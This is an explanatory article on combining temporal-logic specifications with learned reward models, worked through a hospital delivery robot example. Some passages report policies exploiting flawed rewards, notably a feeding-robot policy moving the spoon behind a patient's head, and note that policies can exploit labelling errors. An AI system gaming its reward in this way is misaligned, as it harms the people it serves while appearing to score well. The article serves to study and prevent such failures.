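# Combining symbolic specifications with learned reward models

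## Learned rewards and written specifications

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions or producing text, by letting it try things and adjusting it towards whatever earns a higher numerical reward. In a video game, the reward can be the game's score. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a considerate way of moving through a hospital corridor, so engineers collect human judgments of examples and fit a neural network to them. This network, the reward model, then scores new behaviour in place of the people. The older way to state an objective is to write a specification, which is a requirement in a language with fixed meaning, such as logic, an automaton or a program. Hardware and control engineers have checked their designs against specifications for decades.

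Reward models and specifications fail in different ways. A reward model can capture qualities that reviewers recognise but could not define. It can also learn a spurious cue, a feature that correlated with approval in the training data but was not what people valued. A specification requires exactly what its writers put down, so it covers only what they foresaw and what the system's sensors can detect. A combined system uses the reward model to score quality and the specification to set the requirements that nobody wants to trade away.

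In this example, a hospital delivery robot must collect medicine from the pharmacy before going to the ward, and it must never enter the stairwell zone. Staff have compared clips of past deliveries, and the ones they preferred tended to be quick. A reward model fitted to those comparisons scores four routes as follows.

| Route | What the robot does | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Collects the medicine, cuts through the stairwell zone | 9 |
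| B | Skips the pharmacy, goes straight to the ward | 7 |
| C | Collects the medicine, takes the main corridor | 5 |
| D | Collects the medicine, takes a quiet corridor | 4 |

A policy that maximises the score takes route A, which breaks at least one of the two requirements. Only C and D satisfy both, and C is the right choice because it scores higher. The requirements alone cannot identify C, since they do not distinguish it from D.

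### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Reviewers usually see two responses to the same prompt, or two clips of a robot, and pick the better one. To turn such choices into scores, most reward models rely on a model of paired comparison that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores sets the odds of the choice:

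$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt or situation, $y_w$ the response the reviewer chose, $y_l$ the one the reviewer rejected, and $r$ the network's score. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

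In the robot's scores, the gap of 4 between A and C predicts that reviewers will choose A 98% of the time. The pair adds 0.02 to the loss if a reviewer chooses A and 4.02 if the reviewer chooses C, in which case the next update sharply narrows the gap. The gap of 1 between C and D predicts that reviewers will choose C 73% of the time.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual reward model for text as a language model plus one linear layer, which turns the model's internal representation of the last token into a single number. Developers commonly make only one pass through the comparisons, because reward models overfit quickly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used reward-model data covering 33,000 prompts. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time,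 and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of an unseen group with 69.6%. The models therefore generalised fairly well to new people, but the preferences they predicted were ones on which people often disagreed.

### Training the policy, and holding it back

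Training a policy on the raw score invites trouble, because the reward model has learned from a limited range of responses and its scores mean less the further the policy moves from them. The standard remedy is a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used one on language models, and the InstructGPT team kept it. The policy $\pi$ maximises

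$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to home. A small one gives it more room to chase the score.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use to analyse what happens when developers edit a reward:

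$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the robot's starting policy picks each of the four routes a quarter of the time. With $\beta = 1$, training moves it to A in 86% of deliveries, B in 12%, C in under 2% and D in under 1%. With $\beta = 5$, the shares are 40, 27, 18 and 15%. A larger $\beta$ reduces A's share, but no value of $\beta$ puts C ahead of A. The penalty would help more if the starting policy already avoided the stairwell, but the protection would then come from that policy rather than from the objective. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the size of the scores matters as well as their order.

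### What comparisons leave open

The loss contains only differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no prediction. This is harmless for a chatbot that answers once, and the InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

If reviewers compare clips of equal length, a constant reward for every second cancels out of each comparison, so their preferences don't determine it. This can be a serious problem for a robot that acts over many steps. A reward of minus one per second makes it best to finish quickly, while plus one per second can make it best never to finish. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that, in tasks of variable length, two rewards that differ by a constant can predict identical preferences but have different best policies.

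*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how far unlimited data would determine the reward for several kinds of feedback. With unlimited comparisons of whole episodes, and reviewers who err exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, the data determine the reward except for certain changes that don't affect the best policy, and except on transitions that no episode can reach, where the reward can take any value. For example, if the stairwell door was locked while a hospital gathered clips of its robot for reviewers to compare, no comparison constrains the reward inside the stairwell. Once someone unlocks the door, the robot acts on whatever the network extrapolates.

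The theorem depends heavily on the assumed pattern of errors. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often reviewers pick the worse option shows how far apart the two options are in reward. If reviewers never erred, their choices would show only which option is better, and so would determine the reward less precisely than noisy choices do. Real reviewers neither follow Bradley–Terry exactly nor judge without error, so the theorem describes a best case.

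The gap is wider in practice because real data are finite. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated robot arms on about 52,000 comparisons each. They generated the labels from a known true reward, so the labels contained no human inconsistency. They trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

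| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, almost every training clip showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. "Distance to the mouth" and "signed distance to the mouth", which keeps falling once the spoon has passed the mouth, therefore fitted the comparisons about equally well. The network learned the signed version, and the policy learned to carry the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head. The learned reward scored this policy at 277 and the properly trained one at 124, so weak optimisation cannot explain the failure. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was high despite the flaw, because the held-out clips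 also showed almost only approaches from the front.

Why a cue gains weight is clearest in a simple case. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed direct preference optimization, a method that fits the policy straight to the comparisons with the same logistic loss. They assumed that scores are weighted sums of features and that score gaps are small. Write $\Delta$ for the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, $\mu$ for the average of $\Delta$, and $\Sigma$ for the average of the products of its entries. The weights $\theta$, counted from the starting policy's, then settle where

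$$\Sigma\, \theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mu$$

A spurious feature can enter the learned reward through $\mu$, when chosen responses have more of it, or through $\Sigma$, when it is correlated with a feature people care about. Neither quantity depends on the size of the dataset, so more comparisons from the same source reduce the sampling error but do not change the spurious weight.

Suppose staff chose the more careful delivery in 80% of pairs and the faster one in 70%, and that speed and care are otherwise unrelated. Solving the equation gives speed about half the weight of care. Speed gets no weight if it goes along with approval only because careful deliveries also tend to be fast, and the model measures care properly, because the two effects then cancel. The paper's word "generically" covers this exception. In real datasets, the exception doesn't apply when reviewers respond to the cue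 itself or when the model has no good measure of the real reason.

A model that relies on irrelevant details can become less accurate when their correlation with quality changes. Moya and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on synthetic hotel choices in which price, distance and rating determined quality, while details such as lobby size and number of employees were only correlated with it. Accuracy was 92% on data like the training set, 74% when the irrelevant details were no longer correlated with quality, and 64% when the correlation was reversed.

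In real preference data the cues are milder and harder to classify. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train several popular reward models. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and collected new human votes. Across five features, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's. Models and people disagreed least about list formatting, so part of that 65.5% is probably a real liking for lists. Comparisons alone are rarely enough to tell which part, and suppressing one cue can shift the bias to another.

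### Propositions and temporal logic

A rule about the stairwell applies regardless of what reviewers compared, but it requires someone to define the stairwell zone and a sensor that can detect when the robot is in it.

Specifications are built from propositions, which are statements that are true or false at a given moment. The robot needs three: *medicine* (it holds the medicine), *ward* (it is in the ward) and *stairs* (it is in the stairwell zone). A labelling function determines which propositions hold from raw observations, such as camera images and position readings. Every later step relies on these labels, so mislabelling a doorway produces a precise but wrong verdict on whether the robot met the specification, and a policy can learn to exploit such errors.

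Over time the labels form a sequence, and linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, makes statements about sequences. Besides the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" (∧, ∨, ¬) it has four main operators. X *p* means that *p* holds at the next step, F *p* that *p* holds eventually, and G *p* that *p* holds always. The formula *p* U *q*, read "*p* until *q*", means that *q* holds at some point and *p* holds at every step before it. The robot's task is then

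$$\mathrm{G}\,\neg \textit{stairs} \;\wedge\; (\neg \textit{ward} \;\mathrm{U}\; \textit{medicine}) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{F}\,\textit{ward}$$

Route A breaks the stairwell clause. Route B breaks the "until" clause when the robot enters the ward empty-handed. Routes C and D satisfy the whole formula, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

"Never" rules and "eventually" rules behave differently in training. A rule such as G ¬*stairs* is a safety property, meaning that any run that breaks it does so at an identifiable moment and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. F *ward* is a liveness property. No finite stretch of behaviour can prove that it has been violated, because the robot could still reach the ward later. The "until" clause combines both types by forbidding entry to the ward too early and requiring the medicine to appear at some point.

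Designers need both safety and liveness rules. A robot that never leaves its charging station breaks no safety rule, so either a liveness rule or the learned reward has to get it moving. Engineers often replace the "eventually" in a liveness rule with a deadline. "Reach the ward within ten minutes" is a safety property, because any failure occurs at a definite time, ten minutes after the start.

### An automaton that remembers progress

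Routes A and C both end with the robot in the same ward holding the same medicine, so only their histories distinguish them. A finite automaton can store the part of the history that matters. The automaton for this task has four states: *no medicine*, *carrying*, *delivered* and *failed*. It starts in *no medicine*, moves to *carrying* when the label *medicine* appears, and then moves to *delivered* when *ward* appears. If *stairs* appears before delivery, or *ward* appears while it is still in *no medicine*, it moves to *failed* and stays there. This kind of automaton is enough for tasks that end, but tasks that run forever need one that also tracks which states it visits infinitely often.

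Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use almost the same task to introduce automata that also hand out reward. Their simulated agent must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations, and its world state is its position on a grid. The right move from a given square depends on whether it already has the coffee, which the square does not reveal. They therefore give the policy a pair,

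$$(\text{world state},\ \text{automaton state})$$

and update both parts at every step: the environment moves the world state, and the new labels move the automaton. Given the pair, the reward no longer depends on anything earlier, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies without changes.

Tracking the automaton's state along with the robot's position makes the problem larger. A thousand positions and four automaton states make up to four thousand pairs, and each additional rule can multiply that number again. Because its memory is finite, the automaton can record that the robot has visited the pharmacy, or has visited it twice, but it cannot keep a count with no upper bound.

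### Measuring by how much

An LTL formula is either satisfied or violated, so it doesn't distinguish a robot that clips the edge of the stairwell zone from one that parks in the middle of it. Signal temporal logic (STL) works on real-valued signals, such as distance or speed, and puts time limits on its operators. It also provides a satisfaction margin, usually called "robustness", which is positive when the signal meets the formula and negative when it violates it.

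The calculation starts with the basic conditions, each of which has the form $h(\text{signal}) \geq 0$ and a margin equal to the value of $h$. "Not" flips the sign of a margin, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, "always" takes the smallest over its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) use the formula "at some step from 3 to 5, the signal lies between 0 and 5" and a signal that reads 5, 6, 7, −1, 4, 2 from step 0 onwards. The margin is −1 at step 3, where the signal is 1 below the range; 1 at step 4, where it is 1 below the upper limit; and 2 at step 5, where it is 2 above the lower limit. "Eventually" takes the largest of these, so the formula's margin is 2.

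For the robot's rule "always stay outside the stairwell zone", the margin is the closest distance to the zone in metres or, if the robot enters, minus the depth of its deepest intrusion. This gives a learning algorithm a direction for improvement, which a simple "no" does not. The margin is still a crude measure of quality. It depends only on the worst moment of the trip, and joining a distance rule to a speed rule with "and" means comparing metres with metres per second, so someone has to choose the scales.

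### Ways to join the two

Methods for combining a specification with learned preferences differ mainly in whether the rule applies to the set of allowed policies, the reward, or single actions. The simplest method adds a term for the rule to the learned reward. For instance, Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a fixed number of points per hundred tokens from a reward model's score to shorten a language model's answers.

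| Method | How rule and learned part meet | On the four routes |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Training maximises the learned score among policies that satisfy the specification with high enough probability | A and B drop out; C beats D by 5 to 4 |
| Reward machine | The automaton decides which reward applies at each stage, and the learned score can be one of those rewards | The score pays out only on reaching *delivered*; A and B end in *failed* and earn nothing |
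| Shield | A component with a model of the environment blocks or replaces risky actions, whatever their score | The robot cannot turn into the stairwell; to stop B, the shield must also bar the ward until the robot holds the medicine |
| Weighted formula | Human comparisons set positive weights inside an STL formula; as Karagulle and colleagues note, the weights cannot change the margin's sign | A and B stay negative under any weights; comparisons decide between C and D |
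| Gate or sum | A gate counts the learned score only if a checker accepts the behaviour; a sum adds or subtracts points for the rule | Gate: A and B get 0. Sum: a 3-point penalty leaves A at 6, still ahead of C; it takes more than 4 |

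## Deciding what to write as rules and what to learn

A designer can sort requirements by asking four questions about each. Can a detector check whether the system met it? Is it absolute, or would people accept a small breach in return for a large gain elsewhere? Does it depend on the order of events? Will it still be right in untested settings? The table applies these questions to the hospital robot and to a chat assistant that can use software tools.

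| Requirement | Detectable? | Absolute? | Depends on order? | Right in new settings? | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: stay out of the stairwell zone | Yes, from its position | Yes | No | Yes, once someone maps the building | Rule |
| Robot: collect the medicine before entering the ward | Yes, with a sensor in the tray | Yes | Yes | For deliveries, but not for other errands | Rule with memory |
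| Robot: move considerately around people | Only crudely | No | Partly | Customs differ | Learned reward |
| Assistant: ask before deleting a user's files | Yes, from its action log | Nearly | Yes | Yes | Rule with memory |
| Assistant: give no serious help with mass-casualty weapons | Only with judgment | Yes | No | Yes | Rule with a learned detector |
| Assistant: explain things clearly | No | No | No | Depends on the reader | Learned reward |

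The weapons requirement is awkward because it is absolute but can't be written as a formula. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses the similar case of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer can still write the rule and use a trained model to detect when it applies, but the rule is then only as reliable as that model. OpenAI's rule-based rewards similarly use a language model to check short statements about a response.

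Replacing a vague requirement with one that a sensor can check can lead to behaviour that fails the original requirement. "Keep one metre from people" is easier to check than "move considerately", and the two usually agree, but a robot trained hard on the one-metre rule may wait outside a busy ward all afternoon.

### When the order of events matters

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov reward, which depends on the current state and action but not on how the agent got there. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid may choose any direction but must always move in that direction.

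A smaller version has the robot drive along two stretches of corridor. It may keep left or right, but it must not switch sides between them. Suppose its state in the second stretch doesn't record which side it used in the first. A Markov reward then pays $l_1$ or $r_1$ in the first stretch and $l_2$ or $r_2$ in the second, and whatever the four numbers are,

$$(l_1 + l_2) + (r_1 + r_2) = (l_1 + r_2) + (r_1 + l_2)$$

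The left side is the total reward of the two acceptable routes, and the right side is the total reward of the two unacceptable ones. A Markov reward that ranked both acceptable routes above both unacceptable ones would make the left side larger. The left side is never larger, so no such reward exists.

Such tasks are not rare. When Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a few states, nearly every configuration they tried included some sets that no Markov reward could express.

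One extra piece of memory solves the corridor problem. An automaton can record which side the robot chose first, so the robot can earn reward for matching it. The theorem is therefore a reason to track history, and it doesn't rule out reward maximisation. It also matters little for a reward model that scores a complete chat response, because that model takes the whole response as input. The limit applies again when an assistant earns reward step by step over a long task.

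Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward for a known, finite environment, or reports that none exists. But they prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without any single reward working in both. A reward tuned in one hospital may therefore fail in another, whereas the rule "stay on one side" keeps its meaning in both as long as the labelling function works in both.

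### When a rule has no deadline

Theorists often want a learner to be "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that after a certain number of trials it will, with high probability, have a policy close to the best one. The number may grow with the size of the environment and the precision required, but it must not depend on unknown details such as how rare an event is. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proved that this guarantee is possible for an LTL objective if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula holds.

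Their argument uses two environments that look alike. In hospital terms, the robot stands at a locked ward door with two buttons. One button eventually opens the door and the other eventually jams it for good, but each press has only a probability $p$ of doing anything. The objective is F *ward*. Pressing the right button for ever succeeds with certainty, and pressing the wrong one fails with certainty. Until something happens, the robot can only guess which is which, and the chance that something happens within $N$ presses is

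$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

For a thousand presses, this is 63% if $p$ is one in a thousand and 0.1% if $p$ is one in a million. For any number of trials the designer picks, some value of $p$ makes that number too small. "Never jam the door" has the same problem, so it is not enough for a specification to be a safety property.

A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has ten minutes and presses once a second, the right button opens the door with probability at most $600p$, which is 0.06% when $p$ is one in a million. A wrong guess then barely lowers the robot's chance of opening the door. Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, has a similar effect, because events too rare to show up in training then matter little.

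In practice this limit is mild for the robot, since "stay out of the stairwell during a delivery of at most ten minutes" is a good rule. Extra knowledge also helps, such as a known minimum probability for any event that can happen. The theorem concerns learning by trial and error, so a monitor can still detect a violation of G ¬*stairs* as soon as it happens.

Designers should be more careful with methods that appear to train directly on unbounded formulas. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reviews several that convert the formula into an automaton with adjustable settings. The converted objective has the same best policy as the formula only in a limit of those settings that no training run can reach, so a policy can be optimal for the converted objective but not for the formula.

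### Strict priority or a price

An absolute rule suggests a lexicographic objective, in which the system first minimises the risk of breaking the rule and uses the learned score only to choose between options with equally low risk.

Suppose that crowds push the robot into the stairwell zone in two out of 10,000 deliveries on route C and one out of 10,000 on route D. We write $R$ for this risk and $S$ for the learned score, which is still 5 for C and 4 for D.

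| Objective | Choice |
|---|---|
| Strict priority: minimise $R$, then maximise $S$ among ties | D |
| Constraint: maximise $S$ subject to $R \leq 0.001$ | C |
| Price: maximise $S - \lambda R$ | C, unless $\lambda$ exceeds 10,000 |

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, explain why no single reward can express strict priority in general. Ordinary expected utility theory assumes continuity, which means that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the first and third is exactly as good as the second. Under their "Safety First" axiom, any gamble with even a tiny chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe option. No gamble between a safe trip on C and the stairwell is then exactly as good as a safe trip on D, so continuity fails. Representing these preferences takes two numbers, the probability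 of safety and the expected score given safety, compared in that order.

Strict priority has a technical advantage over constraints. Shakerinava and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, a single deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state under strict priority, whereas the best constrained policy may have to randomise and may depend on the starting state. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed several algorithms for strict priority and proved that they converge to optimal policies.

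But strict priority ignores the size of a difference. D would win if its risk were one in a billion lower than C's, even if C scored 500. Never leaving the charging station is safer than either option, so strict priority would keep the robot there and the learned score would never count.

A penalty fails in the opposite way, by being too small to outweigh the learned score. A penalty of more than 4 points was enough to put route A behind C, but a learned score has no natural upper limit. In the feeding experiment by Tien and colleagues, the learned reward scored the flawed policy 153 points above the properly trained one, so a 100-point penalty would have left the flawed policy ahead. A large enough penalty may exist for a fixed, known environment, but the same penalty can be too small in another building.

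Strict priority is defensible when the system can always comply through its own choice of action. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives strict priority to seven hard constraints, including the one on mass-casualty weapons, and uses them to filter possible actions. The constraints restrict what Claude does and don't require it to prevent harm by others, so refusing always satisfies them. They apply only to flagrant cases, and Askell and colleagues accept that they will sometimes give the wrong answer. Everything else is ordered more loosely, with safety generally outweighing helpfulness but helpfulness still counting as more than a tie-breaker.

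For the robot, the equivalent rule is "never steer into the stairwell zone", which it can always obey. The risk of a crowd pushing the robot in is never zero, so a constraint with a threshold suits that risk better. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that engineers often derive such thresholds from component failure rates and a broader argument about what is acceptable in use. A weighted penalty makes sense where people would trade one thing for another, such as accepting ten seconds of delay to give a patient on crutches more room, and where the learned score stays within a known range.

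### Starting from the specification

Some researchers would start with the specification and use learned parts only where necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an advanced AI should act only with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee requires a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both.

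Their case is based on the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. They add that a learned reward is hard to interpret and that even unlimited data often don't determine it. They still allow some learning, and one level on their scale of specifications combines logic at the top with neural networks that detect the concepts nobody can define.

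The main objection is that this moves the problem elsewhere. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and that the effort would be better spent studying the threats directly. For example, the talk criticizes a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, which would require biological knowledge that nobody has. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replied that the machine would only check sequences against an approved list. That specification is feasible, but whoever approves the list still has to make the hard judgment about which sequences are safe.

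Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. The model also doesn't have to predict exactly, as long as its bounds are true. Ammann concedes that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, and recommends it for systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. By that standard, the approach suits the robot's map and routes but not most of a chat assistant's tasks.

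The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. In November 2025 the agency stopped the part that would have developed specialised AI models. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models would probably acquire the needed abilities anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" less likely than before. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is putting £22 million into eight projects on provably secure software and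 hardware.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so it is not evidence that the mathematics failed. But it moves the programme towards software, where a formal model can match the real system most closely. In the thesis, Ammann also expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions. Hatfield-Dodds had already doubted these, and user studies have found that people often misread formal specifications.

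### Starting from the learned reward

The opposite view favors learning, because the qualities people value most in an assistant, such as tact, clarity and good judgment, have no formula. A reward model can also improve with each new round of comparisons, whereas a written rule changes only when someone rewrites it.

Askell and colleagues make a related, more general argument about rules and judgment. They argue that rules don't cover every situation, and that training on a narrow rule may have broad side effects. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person, might generalise to being the kind of entity that puts protecting itself from blame ahead of the person's needs. They present this as their current understanding of how training works.

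But data can correct a learned reward only in the situations they cover. More comparisons from the same source would probably not have fixed Tien and colleagues' feeding reward. Correcting it requires clips of the spoon approaching from other directions, and someone will know to collect those only after foreseeing the flaw or seeing it happen. Waiting for a flaw to appear is acceptable when the flaw is that a chatbot's answers are too long, but it is a poor way to learn that a robot will drive into a stairwell. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that judgment is somewhat less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate, and they keep hard constraints as a backstop.

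### Dividing the work

Makarova and Abbas put the mission in the reward and the norms in a logical formula. They describe a home-care robot that reminds someone to take medication, helps with the shower and makes breakfast, and earns more for finishing these tasks quickly. The household expects breakfast to follow the shower on most days, and medication to follow breakfast except on fasting days. The fastest order may clash with these expectations, and the person may also linger over coffee. A single reward that balances all this is hard to design, so their algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the formula. It guarantees only a local optimum, so a better policy may exist.

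This is the best default for both the robot and the assistant. Dalrymple and colleagues allow learned detectors, and Askell and colleagues keep a few absolute rules, so in practice they disagree about how much to write as rules and how much to learn.

The main objection to dividing requirements between rules and a learned reward model is that both can miss the same situations. The people who write the rules often also choose the comparisons used to train the model, so a situation they never thought of will have neither a rule nor any data. Requirements also don't always fit entirely into one category. A requirement that something happen "on most days", for example, is partly a norm and partly a preference.

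Adding a learned reward can also push the robot towards the limit of what a rule permits, which the rule alone doesn't do. If the reward favours short routes, the best permitted route will often run along the edge of the stairwell zone, where a small error in the map or the position sensor puts the robot on the stairs. Drawing the zone half a metre larger than the real stairwell reduces that risk but makes some deliveries longer.

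## Writing the specification and checking that people understand it

A learned reward pushes the policy towards whatever a rule permits, so a small mistake in a formula can change what the robot does. Engineers can write a formula themselves, have a language model translate a plain-language requirement, or infer the formula from examples of acceptable behaviour. In each case someone has to check that the formula matches what people wanted, and evidence suggests that people do this badly.

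### Writing a formula by hand

The writer lists the propositions that the system can detect, splits the requirement into clauses and expresses each clause with temporal operators, often by adapting a standard pattern such as "always avoid". They might first translate "collect the medicine before entering the ward" as "eventually medicine and eventually ward", which requires both events but allows them in any order. The table shows which routes satisfy this formula and three stricter ones.

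| Formula | Ward empty-handed, then pharmacy, stops there | Ward empty-handed, pharmacy, back to ward | Pharmacy, leaves medicine in corridor, ward | Pharmacy, ward with medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F *medicine* ∧ F *ward* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F(*medicine* ∧ F *ward*) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (¬*ward* U *medicine*) ∧ F *ward* | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| (¬*ward* U *medicine*) ∧ F(*ward* ∧ *medicine*) | No | No | No | Yes |

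Under the first formula, the robot can visit the ward empty-handed, then pick up the medicine and stop at the pharmacy, so the patient gets nothing. If the ward is closer than the pharmacy and the learned reward is higher for reaching it quickly, training will push the robot towards this route.

The second formula has the standard form for visiting two places in order. It requires a ward visit after the pickup but doesn't forbid an earlier one. The third is the robot's specification so far, without the stairwell clause. It also has a gap, because the robot can pick up the medicine, leave it on a bench and go to the ward without it. Only the last formula requires the robot to be in the ward while holding the medicine.

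Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how often people make mistakes like these. Two of the team had attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker explained LTL incorrectly and nobody in the audience noticed. In the first of four rounds, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote and answered questions. The team then gave the questions that had exposed the most misunderstandings to 57 students from the following year, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who reasoned aloud. Participants translated between English and LTL in both directions and judged whether sequences satisfied a formula. The questions were about a panel of three coloured lights or, in the last round, a locomotive.

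| Group | Wrong answers, English to LTL | Wrong answers, LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students reasoning aloud | 47% | 24% |

These rates probably overstate the errors in everyday work, since the researchers chose questions that had caused trouble. But the formulas were much shorter than most real specifications, and even experienced users got more than a quarter of the writing questions wrong.

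The most common error in writing formulas was to leave out "always". In the robot's specification, ¬*stairs* without the G keeps the robot out of the stairwell only at the first moment. When reading formulas, about half of the 57 students thought "*p* until *q*" could hold even if *q* never happened. If that were correct, ¬*ward* U *medicine* would let the robot sit in its charging station forever. Others thought *p* had to stop being true once *q* began, or attached a condition to the wrong moment.

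### Translating with a language model

A developer gives the model the available propositions, the rules of the logic and a few worked examples, and the model writes a formula for each instruction. Researchers measure accuracy by comparing each formula with a reference formula. The strictest fair test is equivalence, meaning that exactly the same sequences satisfy both, and software can check this automatically.

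Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, used this test on two leading models and on small translators that run on a robot.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small local translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 678 robot instructions with numbered places and objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| 1,992 sentences describing nested formulas | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
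| 599 commands for a mine rover with 36 fixed propositions | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

For the robot instructions and the rover, the small translator chooses answers to a fixed list of questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one. A program then assembles the formula from standard patterns, so every formula is well formed. However, an expert has to write the questions and supply a formula for each pattern, and the translator cannot handle a requirement that fits none of the patterns.

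Translating English into complicated formulas is still difficult for language models. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several models could recover 1,475 randomly generated formulas from English descriptions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded about 69% of the time, and accuracy fell as the formulas became longer and more deeply nested. Random formulas are stranger than most real requirements, so these results provide little evidence of how well models would translate a short rule for a delivery robot.

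Real requirements are also difficult because they often leave timing implicit. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, and GPT-4o, a much older model, translated only 49 correctly when given no examples. In one case its formula required an output as soon as the system entered a mode, although the requirement allowed for a delay. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that length was a poor guide to difficulty. All the models it tested correctly translated one requirement with many propositions, because its wording closely followed the structure of the formula. In another case, a model produced a formula that looked like an ordinary "if this, then that" rule but had the wrong truth conditions.

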